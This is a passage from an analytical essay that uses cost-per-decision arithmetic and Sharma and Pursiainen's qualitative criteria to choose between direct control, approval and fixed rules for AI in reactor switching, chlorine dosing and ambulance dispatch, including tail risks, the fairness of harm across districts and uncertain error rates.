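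Another alternative is to install better equipment. EPRI writes that adding reactors or devices that adjust reactive power continuously is almost always the preferred remedy for overvoltage. Spain's energy ministry, MITECO, plans twenty new reactors, eight magnetically controlled ones that allow finer adjustment, and four electronic compensators. It expects the new equipment to save €440 to 460 million a year by reducing how often gas plants are paid to run for technical reasons. Once the equipment is installed, an AI that switches reactors will have less to improve.

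The AI's error rate in shadow mode, with an engineer judging each disagreement, is the measurement most likely to change the answer for routine switching. For fast rises, it is how often the AI and the threshold switch each fail when tested on the same simulated events.

### Chlorine dosing

The AI proposes a setpoint every hour, and the fixed rival is a seasonal schedule that sets the chlorine level by water temperature. With a harm of $500 per wrong setpoint, the schedule is cheapest. If the owner narrows the range the AI may command, so that a wrong setpoint does only $200 of harm, the costs per decision become:

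| Option, with tighter limits | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Direct control | $2.00 |
| Approval of each change | $3.40 |
| Seasonal schedule | $3.96 |

Direct control is cheapest when *p* is below about 2%, and the schedule is cheapest above that. Approving each change is not the cheapest option at any error rate, because an operator's check costs $2, half of what a correct setpoint gains.

Reviewing less often could make approval mode the cheaper option. Suppose the operator approves a plan for the whole day each morning and spends $6 of time on it, or $0.25 per hourly setpoint. Approval then costs $1.65 per setpoint, which is less than direct control. But a morning plan can't account for a storm that develops later in the day. If planning a day ahead raises the error rate from 1% to more than about 1.4%, hourly direct control is cheaper again.

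The comparison so far leaves out a biased analyser, which makes every decision wrong until someone finds the bias. Suppose the analyser shifts twice a year and each shift does $1,000 of harm a day. If staff take 40 days to notice, the yearly cost is $80,000 under either advice or direct control. A weekly hand test that reliably detects the shift would find it after three and a half days on average, reducing the yearly cost to $7,000. That saves $73,000 a year, about six times the roughly $12,000 saved by choosing direct control over hourly approval.

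The key measurement is M, the gain over the schedule. If M is $1 an hour instead of $4, the schedule beats the AI in all these modes. The owner can measure M by alternating weekly between the AI and the schedule and testing samples by hand at the far end of the pipes.

### Ambulance allocation

The measure here is the average delay to patients, and the baseline is a fixed rule that sends the nearest free ambulance. An AI might do better by keeping one ambulance near a district where the next call is likely. Direct control does much better than advice, because checking the AI's advice takes 20 seconds per call, which uses up most of the 30 seconds that a good choice saves.

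A dispatcher can also check after the ambulance has left. If the software sends a vehicle at once and the dispatcher redirects the call 20 seconds later when the choice looks wrong, only the redirected patients lose those 20 seconds. With the same catch and refusal rates, patients lose about 12 seconds on average instead of 14. This advantage is small, and if dispatchers overrule more than about 14% of good choices, patients would be better off if dispatchers never intervened. The air traffic controllers in Westin's study refused far more than that.

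In a failure like London's in 1992, wrong vehicle records could raise the error rate sharply. At 10%, direct control would lose 48 seconds and the nearest-ambulance rule would appear better, losing 27. But the rule's figure is too low, because the rule uses the same records and would also send vehicles that aren't there. A dispatcher who hears the crews on the radio has information that neither program has. Every hour, the service should measure how often the software chooses a vehicle that is unavailable or in the wrong place. A rise in that figure is a good trigger for returning the choice to people.

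### Published criteria for choosing a mode

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses qualitative criteria, not costs, to choose among four kinds of oversight. Full automation suits routine operation and actions that people are too slow to take, such as preventing cascading electrical failures, provided the design itself ensures safety. Supervised autonomy, in which a person can interrupt, suits steady operation and predictive maintenance. Mandatory approval suits high-consequence decisions such as restoring service or reconfiguring a network. In a crisis, people should set the goals and limits, and the AI should work only within them.

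| Function | Cheapest option above | Nearest criterion in Sharma and Pursiainen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast voltage rise | Threshold switch, or direct control once the AI has proved better | Full automation |
| Routine reactor switching | Approval | Approval (reconfiguration) or supervised autonomy (steady operation) |
| Chlorine setpoint within tight limits | Direct control, or approval of a daily plan | Supervised autonomy |
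| Ambulance allocation | Software sends, dispatcher may redirect | Approval, if an error could cause major harm |

The two methods agree most in the extreme cases. In the reactor case, the criteria support both advice and control, because switching a reactor is part of steady operation and also reconfigures the network. But under the formula, the choice depends on whether the AI's error rate is above or below 0.8%.

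They disagree about ambulances. A rule that requires approval wherever an error could cause major harm does not account for the harm caused by waiting. Sharma and Pursiainen list response time, risk, task complexity and cognitive load as factors to consider, but give no way to weigh response time against the severity of an error. Their table of sectors does not cover dispatch. For health care, they consider hospital robots and robot-assisted surgery and make approval the default, which seems right for a surgical robot that can safely pause.

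*Resilience Meets Autonomy* argues from law, standards and research on crises, and contains no test data. Its strongest point, which the formula handles badly, is that crises often go beyond the variation in an AI's training data, so the usual error rate may not apply. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that a system may need to switch between modes as conditions change. The owner should therefore do the calculation once for normal conditions and again, with a much higher *p*, for emergencies, and decide beforehand what triggers the switch.

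### Where a single cost figure misleads

The $200 of harm from a wrong chlorine setpoint leaves out the risk of a disease outbreak. If one wrong setpoint in 10 million causes an outbreak costing $50 million, the average harm per wrong setpoint rises by $5, too little to change the choice. If one in 10,000 does, the harm rises by $5,000, and the AI costs $52 per decision under direct control and $28 with approval, against $3.96 for the schedule. No plant will see enough wrong setpoints to tell these two cases apart. An average also counts one outbreak the same as 250,000 errors of $200, which few people would accept. Sheridan and Parasuraman discussed criteria other than expected value for such decisions. A practical one is to require interlocks or hard limits that make the catastrophe physically implausible, and to compare costs only among the options that meet it.

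**Unfair distribution of harm.** An AI that keeps ambulances in the city centre might reach 90% of callers 20 seconds sooner and the other 10%, who live in outlying villages, two minutes later. The average wait falls by 6 seconds, which is an improvement under the formula. The service should compare response times by district and by urgency before looking at the average, and decide how much longer anyone may wait so that others are reached sooner. The people who answer for the service should make that decision, rather than leave it to whatever objective the AI's developers chose.

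**Unknown error rates.** If most utilities can't reconstruct what an AI did, as an expert told Wilden, they can't count its errors either. An owner can still test whether the choice stays the same across the plausible range of error rates. The chlorine AI with tighter limits, for example, beats the schedule if its error rate is below about 2%. Ninety days without an error puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at 0.14% if the hourly decisions are independent, and direct control wins easily at that rate. If each day's decisions succeed or fail together, the bound is 3.3%, and the schedule wins. More months of data would narrow the gap between these bounds, but the owner could reduce the harm instead. If even tighter limits kept the harm of a wrong setpoint below about $115 without reducing the AI's gain, direct control would be cheapest even at an error rate of 3.3%.
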